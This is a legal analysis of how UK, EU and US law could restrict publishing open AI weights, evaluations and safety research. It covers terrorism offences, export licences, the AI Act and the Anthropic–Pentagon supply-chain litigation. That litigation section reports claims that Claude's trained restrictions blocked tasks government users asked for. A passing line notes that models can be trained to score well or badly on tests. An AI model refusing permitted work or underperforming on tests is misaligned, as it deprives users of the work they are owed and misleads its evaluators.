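The evaluator in release B would rarely be liable for aiding, because publishing success rates and tasks to everyone gives no particular attacker special help. It could be liable if it privately advised a gang on which model would best defeat a victim's defences, even if it used only figures from its public report. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not make an independent evaluator liable for a catastrophe, because it covers only frontier developers. The bill also exempts suppliers of evaluation tools, unless they direct or materially shape the model's development.

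The university group in release C is just as far from aiding a crime. If a stranger reverses its code to restore a model's knowledge of pathogens, the group may have foreseen the danger, but it did not intend the stranger to succeed. A clause on "contributing" would expose the group to more liability because its code did help the stranger. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts accredited universities but could still affect the group's work. A company that lent the group a frontier model might be liable for a catastrophe involving the group's altered version, so it might refuse to lend the model or demand a veto over publication. Such a veto could also end the group's protection under the export rules.

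## Testing a restriction in UK and European courts

A British publisher facing a ban or a criminal charge would rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the Convention, and British judges apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. Weights probably qualify for protection more easily under Article 10 than under the First Amendment, but governments also find it easier to justify restricting them.

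### The four questions under Article 10

Judges first ask whether the state has interfered with someone's freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". Convictions, fines and publication bans count as interference, and companies as well as individuals can complain, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). A real risk of investigation under an unclear law can also count, so a publisher does not always have to wait for a prosecution before complaining.

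Article 10 covers sharing files online, even copyrighted files shared for profit, according to the Council of Europe's *Freedom of expression and information*. A judge could therefore accept that posting weights is protected without deciding whether anyone can read them. The government might reply, as it would in the United States, that people run weights rather than read them. But the Strasbourg court interprets expression very broadly, and has applied Article 10 to two people who hung dirty laundry on the railings of the Hungarian parliament.

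The government must then show that the interference was "prescribed by law". People must be able to find the law and reasonably foresee the consequences of their actions, with a lawyer's help if necessary. The court tolerates some vagueness and expects professionals to take special care. It is stricter about laws that give officials unlimited power. In 2020 it ruled against Russia because prosecutors could issue warnings under "anti-extremism" laws with almost no limits on their discretion. A company could make the same objection to a statute that let a minister ban any "dangerous" model without defining danger.

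The restriction must also serve an aim listed in Article 10. The government would usually pass this stage easily, because the list includes national security, public safety and preventing crime, though not keeping a commercial lead in AI.

Most cases depend on the final question of whether the restriction was "necessary in a democratic society". The government must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The court treats "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful" or "desirable". States have some room for judgement, less when they restrict the press and more when they restrict commercial speech.

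The court examines general bans somewhat differently. In 2013 it upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because Parliament and the British courts had carefully reviewed the need for it. The stronger the general case for such a law, the less weight the court gives to its effect on one publisher. A licensing law that Parliament had debated with good evidence would therefore be easier to defend than an order that a minister wrote quickly.

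### Orders that stop publication in advance

Article 10 contains no presumption against prior restraint. The leading case concerns *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British Security Service (MI5). In July 1986 an English judge temporarily barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from publishing Wright's allegations. The book came out in the United States a year later, but on July 30, 1987 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, kept the ban in place, and it lasted until October 1988.

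In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that the dangers of prior restraint call for "the most careful scrutiny". It held by 14 votes to 10 that the ban was justified up to July 30, 1987, because nobody yet knew exactly what the manuscript contained and an insider's memoirs might well damage the service. It held unanimously that the ban was unjustified after that date, because the American edition had destroyed the secrecy the ban was meant to protect.

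The part of the ban that the court upheld had lasted more than a year, and the government had shown only a risk of damage. An American court applying Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case would almost certainly have refused to impose that ban.

The Strasbourg court took a similar view of published secrets in *Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995). Dutch authorities had seized an issue of a weekly magazine that contained a confidential report, but the publishers reprinted and distributed it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Court of Human Rights*, the court found that withdrawing the issue from circulation was unnecessary, partly because so many people already had access to the information. A company whose weights had leaked widely could cite both rulings. The government would answer that weights differ from a secret, which loses its value once it is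 out, because every new copy of a hacking model can equip another attacker.

Section 12 of the Human Rights Act has since made temporary injunctions harder to get. A court may not stop publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. In *Cream Holdings v. Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords held that "likely" usually means more likely than not, but that a lower probability can be enough when the feared harm is particularly grave. The government would rely on that exception in a case about a pandemic pathogen, much as Judge Warren relied on the severity of nuclear war in the *Progressive* case. Section 12 applies only to court orders, so it would not restrain a minister who already had statutory power to stop a release.

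### What Article 15 allows in an emergency

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend (or "derogate from") some of its Convention obligations in a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why.

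Courts can review the decision. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency, but held that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free.

Ministers might not need Article 15 to stop release A, because Article 10 already permits necessary restrictions for national security. Derogation would matter more if they wanted a broader or longer ban than Article 10 allows. They would then have to show that a model or group of models threatened the life of the nation, which is a much higher threshold than a serious attack on one hospital group.

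A state cannot suspend Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even in an emergency. The article forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful when they committed them. If Parliament banned open-weight releases in 2027, prosecutors could not charge a company for uploading a model in 2026. They might still charge it for keeping the download page open after the ban began.

### What British judges can do about an Act of Parliament

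British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, whereas American judges can refuse to enforce an Act of Congress that violates the First Amendment. Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act, British judges must interpret an Act compatibly with the Convention so far as possible, even if that means departing from the Act's most natural meaning. If that is impossible, a senior court can make a declaration of incompatibility under section 4. The declaration leaves the Act in force, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to change it.

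A researcher could therefore win the human-rights argument and still be guilty. The superintelligence bill might produce that result if it became law, because a court would struggle to read a safety-research exception into a clause that expressly rules out good motives as a defence. The researcher could then apply to the European Court of Human Rights. A ruling in the researcher's favour would oblige the United Kingdom to remedy the violation, but would not itself repeal the Act.

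Publishers have a better remedy against ministers' own decisions. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for public authorities to violate Convention rights, unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice. A court can quash an unlawful decision and sometimes award damages. Judges can also quash most regulations, including emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. That Act treats them as secondary legislation for this purpose, even when they amend an Act of Parliament.

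### British offences of holding and spreading dangerous material

Three terrorism offences show how British courts apply these principles to information. Each carries up to 15 years in prison.

| Offence | Conduct | What protects the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Section 57, Terrorism Act 2000 | Possessing an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose | Showing that there was no such purpose |
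| Section 58, Terrorism Act 2000 | Collecting, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | A reasonable excuse |
| Section 2, Terrorism Act 2006 | Distributing a terrorist publication, intending to encourage or assist terrorism or being reckless about it | A limited defence for people who did not endorse material that encourages terrorism |

The American offence in section 842(p) does not cover software for attacking computers. British law defines terrorism to include serious disruption of an electronic system, if the attacker wants to influence a government or intimidate the public to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Instructions for a politically motivated attack on a hospital's network could therefore fall under these offences, though an ordinary extortion attack is not terrorism.

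Section 58 creates the greatest risk for researchers because it does not require a terrorist purpose. In *R v G and J* (2009), the House of Lords held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant had control of a record likely to give a terrorist practical help, knew he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. In a 2010 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal distinguished such material from information of general use. According to the 2008 ruling summarised in *K v Regina*, prosecutors cannot use outside evidence of a defendant's plans to bring an innocent-looking document within section 58.

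The Court of Appeal had also held in 2008 that any purpose other than terrorism was a reasonable excuse. The House of Lords rejected that view, pointing out that it would protect a burglar who held details of the Home Secretary's security system because he planned to steal her jewellery. G, one of the defendants, claimed he had collected his material to wind up prison guards. The Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse and that his schizophrenia could not make it one, according to Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13*. In most cases the jury decides whether an excuse is reasonable. The defendant has to produce some evidence of an excuse, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

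Pa Monde Jobe, whom police had arrested in Birmingham with an al-Qaeda training manual among his files, challenged section 58 at the European Court of Human Rights. He argued that nobody could know in advance which excuses a jury would consider reasonable. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the court replied that juries often decide what is reasonable, for example in cases of self-defence. The court found that the offence struck a fair balance because it punished only people without a reasonable excuse. A British offence of possessing dangerous AI information would probably satisfy Article 10 too if it had the same defence.

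Parliament made the defence more predictable in 2019 by stating that academic research and journalism are reasonable excuses. The university group in release C can rely on that wording. A commercial evaluator's position is less certain, but the list of excuses is not exhaustive, so the evaluator could argue that testing a model's safety is just as reasonable. *(Un)reasonable excuses* (Dinesson, 2022) argues for further reform, with particular attention to how the law treats autistic defendants.

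Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 concerns possessing articles for terrorist purposes. It can apply to computer files, and a Belfast judge convicted Abbas Boutrab for having 25 discs of text, photographs and diagrams, according to Judiciary NI. But in *R v Zafar* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five young men who had collected extremist material, because section 57 requires a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism. An evaluator who stores attack tasks for testing does not have them for a terrorist purpose.

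Section 2 covers publication itself, and recklessness is enough to commit the offence. British courts have been less receptive than American ones to free-speech objections to such laws. In 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected a free-expression argument from Terence Brown, who had sold CDs of bomb-making instructions online, and upheld his convictions. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Mohammed Gul, who had been sentenced to five years over videos on YouTube and other sites. It also upheld a very broad definition of terrorism, though the justices disliked relying on prosecutors' discretion to keep the offence within reasonable limits.

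The definition of a terrorist publication in section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 protects most researchers. Material meets the definition only if it encourages terrorism or if readers are likely to understand that its main purpose is to help terrorists, and a safety paper meets neither condition. A "publication" must also contain something to read, hear or watch, so section 2 probably does not cover model weights.

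### The Dutch bird-flu paper

Export law can also restrict research in Europe. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The team had altered the virus genetically and then passed it from ferret to ferret, and it wanted to publish the method in the American journal *Science*.

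The US government had funded the work, so its biosecurity advisers reviewed the manuscript. In December 2011 they unanimously recommended leaving out some of the methods. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The US advisers accepted a revised manuscript in March, though a third of them still objected.

The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes this as the first time any European government had required a scientist to get such a licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. The EU's 2009 export regulation listed highly dangerous H5 bird-flu viruses and controlled the technology needed to produce them. It also treated an email to a recipient outside the EU as an export. According to slides from UNODA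 (2021), Dutch officials saw the licence as the only legal tool they had. Fouchier first resisted, then applied under protest. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without a licence, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

The regulation had two exceptions that might have covered the paper. One was for basic scientific research, meaning work mainly intended to discover fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim. Fouchier claimed this exception. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, pointed out in an interview with The Trench that Fouchier had elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Many AI safety papers have the same problem, because presenting a method as a practical safeguard makes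 it harder to call the work basic research.

The other exception covered information in the public domain. Fouchier had already announced his main result in Malta, but the detailed methods would become public only when *Science* printed them, after the manuscript had left the EU. American export rules let authors send unpublished manuscripts to journals abroad, but the European exception contained no such permission.

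The Dutch government granted the licence on April 27, 2012, partly because of the American advisers' favourable opinion, according to its *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). *Science* published the paper, but Erasmus went to court over the principle of requiring a licence. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, relying partly on the need to stop the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier told a newspaper he was "stunned", according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would also need permits.

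In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling without deciding whether the government could demand a licence. It reasoned that Erasmus had already received the licence, so the district court should never have heard the case. The Dutch government still considered its approach vindicated. Van der Bruggen thought that researchers would have to keep applying, and that anyone who wanted a ruling on the licence requirement itself should sue before applying or after a refusal.

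The case is weak precedent, but it shows that a publisher who applies for permission under protest may get it and lose the chance to find out whether it was needed. Similar disputes could still arise, because the EU kept both exceptions when it replaced the 2009 regulation in 2021, and Great Britain kept the 2009 version after leaving the EU. The university group in release C should be especially careful with a detailed list of facts about controlled pathogens.

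Enemark criticises the choice between censorship and full publication. He proposes a "targeted export" licence that would let researchers send sensitive findings to selected recipients. This would suit the list in release C better than it would suit open weights, because one recipient could repost a model for everyone.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power over AI models. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, but it applies to British and American companies that supply general-purpose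 models in the EU.

The Commission can act without declaring an emergency, but only "where necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction or withdrawal as the most extreme measure. The AI Office, which enforces the rules within the Commission, can first discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let officials inspect weights and source code.

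Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The rules also cover models that a provider supplies free of charge "in the course of a commercial activity". The company in release A would almost certainly be covered if its model were large enough.

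The Act gives researchers more protection by excluding models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university that posts altered weights under a licence allowing any use might lose the scientific research exclusion, though it could still argue that it was not acting commercially. The Act does not restrict evaluation reports or papers.

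The main weakness of Article 93 is that the Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the market, but by then it is too late to recall open weights. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a first upload, because the Act excludes work before release. The EU has been amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, so a provider should check the current text. A provider could challenge an order in the EU's General Court under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression much as Article 10 does and also protects scientific research.

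### Applying Article 10 to the three releases

| Issue | Article 10 in the UK | First Amendment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Is posting weights protected? | Probably | Unsettled |
| Can officials stop protected material in advance? | Yes, if a court finds it necessary after careful scrutiny | Only in extreme cases |
| Can recklessness be enough for a publication offence? | Yes, at least for terrorist publications | Probably not for factual information |
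| What if an Act violates the right? | It stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it | Courts refuse to enforce it |

**Release A.** If a minister with a clear statutory power barred the upload, the case would depend on whether the ban was necessary. The government would have a good chance of winning if it had evidence that the model could disable hospitals, limited the order to a few weeks, and explained why defenders needed that time. An indefinite ban based on one test score would be much harder to defend, because milder measures, such as giving defenders early access, might work.

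The company should also show the court any comparable models that are already public. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that had shut an Iranian bank out of British financial markets, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed the same risk. That case concerned property rights, but the same reasoning would help a company whose rivals had already published similar models.

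An American court might reject the company's case at the outset by ruling that weights are not speech. But if the company won that point, the government could face a heavier burden than in Britain.

**Release B.** A ban on publishing the success rates would probably fail in both countries, because the rates contribute to public debate and the Strasbourg court often protects researchers and campaign groups much as it protects the press. A British court would be more willing than an American one to stop the evaluator from publishing tasks that contain working attacks, especially if the order left the rest of the report alone. The evaluator should consider section 58 before it collects tasks on explosives or pathogens, because collecting them can be an offence even if it never publishes them. It should record why it needs each task and who has access.

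**Release C.** A ban on the paper would be hard to justify under Article 10, for much the same reasons as in the United States. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a greater threat. A British court might accept that requirement for the list of dangerous topics if officials had to decide quickly and give reasons, whereas an American court would probably treat it as a prior restraint. The altered weights fall between the paper and the list. The group could argue that its version is safer than the original, and the government would need evidence that people could easily restore what the group had removed.

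## Challenging an order or a charge

An American publisher who thinks an order or a criminal law is invalid must decide whether to publish before a court agrees. The publisher has four main options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask officials for a ruling or a licence | Little legal risk if they approve | They may refuse, delay or add conditions |
| Sue before any order or charge | A judge can settle the question before anyone faces prison | The judge may dismiss the case because the threat is too vague |
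| Obey an order and sue | No penalties while the case continues | The release may lose its value first |
| Publish, and raise the objection as a defence | No delay | Fines or prison, for a release that nobody can undo |

BIS, the export-control bureau, normally has 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, though requests for more information can pause that period. A company can appeal against a refusal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, and the refusal stands during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. A company that disputes the need for a licence should say so in its application. Even then, an approval may end the dispute without settling whether a licence was needed, as it did for Ron Fouchier's bird-flu paper.

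Publishing first is reasonable for the evaluator in release B, who has strong arguments and has received no order. If the company in release A has received a letter, publishing first is its most dangerous choice, because prosecutors would use the letter to show that the company broke the law wilfully. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting anything.

### Suing before being charged

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a publisher who sues before an order or law is enforced against it must show that it faces a real threat of enforcement. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let a campaign group challenge an Ohio law against false election statements before anyone had prosecuted the group. The group had to show that it intended to say something the Constitution arguably protects, that the law arguably forbade it, and that the threat of enforcement was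 credible.

A warning letter, earlier prosecutions for similar conduct, and officials' refusal to rule out prosecution are all good evidence of a threat. The charity in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* could sue partly because the government had already charged about 150 people under the material-support law. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance, because they could not show that it was certainly about to happen.

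The company in release A could probably sue as soon as it received a letter from BIS. An evaluator that only fears a prosecutor might apply the bomb-making law to its test tasks probably could not. It could write to the Justice Department to ask whether it would be prosecuted. If officials reply that they have no intention of prosecuting, the evaluator can't sue, but it has a useful written assurance. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended similarly in 2003, when the judge told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat.

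Other people can sometimes sue if the publisher is afraid to. TikTok users won their own injunction in 2020, and a scientist who needs a model's weights could claim a right to receive them.

It is better to sue before charges are filed. Federal judges usually refuse to interfere with a state prosecution once it has started, and a defendant in a federal prosecution normally has to raise constitutional objections within the criminal case itself.

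A company that sues early might win a preliminary injunction against enforcement, post the weights and then lose on appeal. The Supreme Court has never settled whether officials could then prosecute it for publishing while the injunction was in force, and justices disagreed about the question in 1982. A cautious company would therefore wait for a final judgment before posting the weights.

### Why a court's injunction is different

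In April 1963 an Alabama judge, after hearing only from the city of Birmingham, ordered Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders not to march without a permit. They considered the order unconstitutional and marched anyway. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold their convictions for contempt of court. The majority thought the order raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the marchers should have asked a court to lift it before disobeying.

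Two years later the Court reversed a conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the same leaders, for the same march. In this case he was charged with breaking the city's permit ordinance, so he could defend himself by showing that the ordinance was unconstitutional. A publisher can therefore usually challenge an invalid law after breaking it, but not an invalid injunction.

*Walker* left room for exceptions where an injunction is transparently invalid or the courts frustrate attempts to challenge it. A federal appeals court used the first exception in 1986 to reverse a contempt conviction against the *Providence Journal*, which had published FBI surveillance material despite a temporary order forbidding it. But the full court added in 1987 that a publisher should normally seek an emergency appeal before publishing. Few lawyers would advise relying on this exception for weights, because no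 appeals court has decided whether weights are speech and a judge would therefore struggle to call an order transparently invalid.

A letter from an agency is more like the ordinance than the injunction. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant in a civil enforcement case can normally argue that an agency misread its statute, unless Congress has said otherwise. Congress did so during the Second World War, when it required anyone who objected to a price control to go to a special court within 60 days. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had not gone to that court. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for final orders.

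Officials can also ask a judge to enforce an agency's order. If the judge issues an injunction, *Walker* applies from then on.

### What a court can review in an export case

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from those provisions, so a company that receives a BIS letter probably cannot win just by showing that officials misunderstood its model.

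A publisher can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar courts from hearing such claims unless Congress clearly says so. The older export statute had a similar exemption from judicial review, but in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992) the Ninth Circuit accepted that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers.

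The second kind of claim is hard to win. The Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that it generally requires an agency to have defied a specific prohibition in a statute, and likened it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A company relying on the published exclusion would struggle to meet this test because the exclusion is in BIS's regulations, not in the 2018 Act. The same argument would be stronger as a defence to a criminal charge, where prosecutors would have to prove that the weights needed a licence, but using it that way would mean risking prison.

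The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which is one reason TikTok could argue in 2020 that officials had exceeded their authority under the statute. A company should check which statute an order cites before choosing its claims.

### Anthropic's suits over the Pentagon designation

Two courts reviewed the same events in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and reached opposite results. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a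 supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in both San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under one of those statutes. It claimed that officials had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process, exceeded their powers and acted arbitrarily.

| Question | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
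|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, because the statute requires no bad motive |
| Did officials retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, they objected to its refusal of a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice first | Yes, prompt notice afterwards was enough |

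Lin found the government's evidence weak. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that danger after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

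In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas found "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. A recent dispute had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed during an overseas operation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deceptive, subversive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.

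The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but does not revive the wider measures that Lin held unlawful. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

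### What carries over to a publication case

Lin's reasoning on retaliation could help the company in release A even if weights are not speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. If officials blocked release A after the company had criticised them in public, the criticism would be the protected speech, but the claim fails if they were worried only about the model.

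The D.C. Circuit's decision is a weaker precedent for a publication ban than it first appears, because it concerned what the Pentagon buys. Governments have more freedom as customers than as regulators, and a ban on posting weights would clearly be regulation. Lin refused to apply the more lenient free-speech test for government contractors, partly because Hegseth's directive covered business unrelated to the military.

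The two courts' disagreement about process matters more. The procurement statute lets officials delay notice when there is an urgent national security need, and the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's chance to respond afterwards satisfied the Constitution. Officials could argue urgency more convincingly for an upload, which they cannot reverse, than for software already installed on the Pentagon's computers. Mark and Scher call due-process concerns about licensing models "negligible". That may be right for a scheme that includes hearings, but Lin's ruling suggests it is too optimistic about sudden orders.

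Lin's finding that the designation was arbitrary rested on the APA, so it would not carry over to an export letter. A publisher could still use the same kind of evidence, such as a sparse record or shifting reasons, to show that officials were really punishing its speech.

### Deference and secret evidence

The D.C. Circuit said national security assessments call for "more deference". It also accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing less intrusive would work, and let him make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A judge that deferential would probably not make officials try a short delay before banning release A. If the weights count as speech, however, the government must justify the extent of the ban, and judges decide for themselves what the First Amendment requires.

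Officials may also rely on evidence the publisher cannot see. IEEPA lets the government show classified material to the judge alone. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the decision, but not the classified evidence. A publisher should therefore immediately ask for the unclassified record and request that a lawyer with security clearance be allowed to see the rest.

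A defendant in a criminal trial has more protection. Prosecutors cannot ask a jury to convict on evidence they hide from the defendant. If they refuse to disclose a secret the defence needs, the judge can allow a summary in its place or, if that would be unfair, dismiss the charge.

### How long a challenge takes

An emergency order can take effect within hours, as the June 2026 export order did. A lawyer can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order the same day, but even a fast ruling on a preliminary injunction takes weeks. In the supply-chain case, Lin issued one 17 days after Anthropic sued. She delayed it for a week so that the government could seek help from a higher court, and it took effect on April 2, according to Jones Walker, a law firm:

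March 9 to April 2 = 24 days

A lawsuit that moved that fast would have produced no relief from the June order, which officials withdrew in less than three weeks.

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide, even after agreeing to expedite the case. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by about that long, so a company that won after such a delay might find that a rival had already posted an equally good model. The company usually could not recover its lost profits from the government. An evaluation can become outdated just as quickly if the developer replaces the model it describes. The university group's method in release C would probably stay useful for longer.

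Early relief also depends on the kind of harm. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A publisher should therefore emphasise lost speech over lost sales, since courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

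That argument works well for a report or a paper. It is weaker for weights, because allowing the upload for even one day would give the company everything it wants, whatever an appeals court later decides. Many judges would therefore keep the weights offline until the case was over. The company in release A may do better to ask for an early trial than to spend its first month fighting a temporary order.

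## Drafting a restriction that spares safety research

A law meant to stop a catastrophic open-weight release must cover the worst version of release A without restricting evaluators and safety researchers. Careful wording also helps protect the law in court, because American courts can strike down a restriction that is too vague or covers too much lawful speech.

### Vagueness and overbreadth

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. In the 1970s, California police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years under a law that required people on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the law down because each officer could decide what was credible. A ban on releasing "dangerous" weights would have the same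 defect. Requiring proof that people knew what they were doing can help, since such a law is less likely to take anyone by surprise.

A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty. Congress was concerned about videos of people crushing small animals, but the ban covered any depiction of an animal being killed illegally. Because hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., someone who sold a hunting magazine there might have committed a crime. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court struck down the law by eight votes to one. The law exempted work of "serious" scientific, educational or artistic value, but this was not enough because most protected speech has no such value. Congress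 passed a narrower law within eight months.

*Stevens* shows the risk of banning broadly and then exempting research. Even if the government could lawfully punish a person's own conduct, that person can still challenge a law as overbroad because of its effect on others. So if one statute covered both weights and safety papers, the company in release A could challenge the whole statute based on its effect on the papers. A court might instead interpret the statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen*, but a drafter should not count on that.

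### Choosing what to restrict

A law could restrict weights, code or ideas. A restriction on weights is the most likely to survive in court because weights have the weakest claim to be speech. The argument for going further is that a good enough paper could help a rival build the same model. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. But a ban on publishing ideas is the kind of prior restraint that courts are most likely to reject. A law limited to weights should still cover small files of weight changes that turn a harmless public model into a dangerous one.

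A law could define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure and which developers know in advance, but this would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Test scores are a closer measure of danger, though tests become outdated and developers can train models to do well or badly on them. Forecasts of deaths or damage measure what legislators care about most, but they are the hardest to make. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which developers must notify officials, and require evidence of likely harm before anyone can stop a release.

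The British superintelligence bill calls an improvement in a dangerous skill "material" if an expert would see a "meaningful increase". This definition is worth avoiding because two experts could easily disagree about what is meaningful. The bill would also make the Home Secretary give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" before requiring safety precautions. According to the text from ControlAI, the assessment would describe the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give evidence that the precautions go no further than the threats require. An American law could copy this measure by requiring a similar explanation for each order.

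Officials could measure a new model's added risk against everything already public or only against other open models. The second comparison is more realistic for a skill such as autonomous hacking, which a book cannot provide. That comparison should include foreign models, since Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

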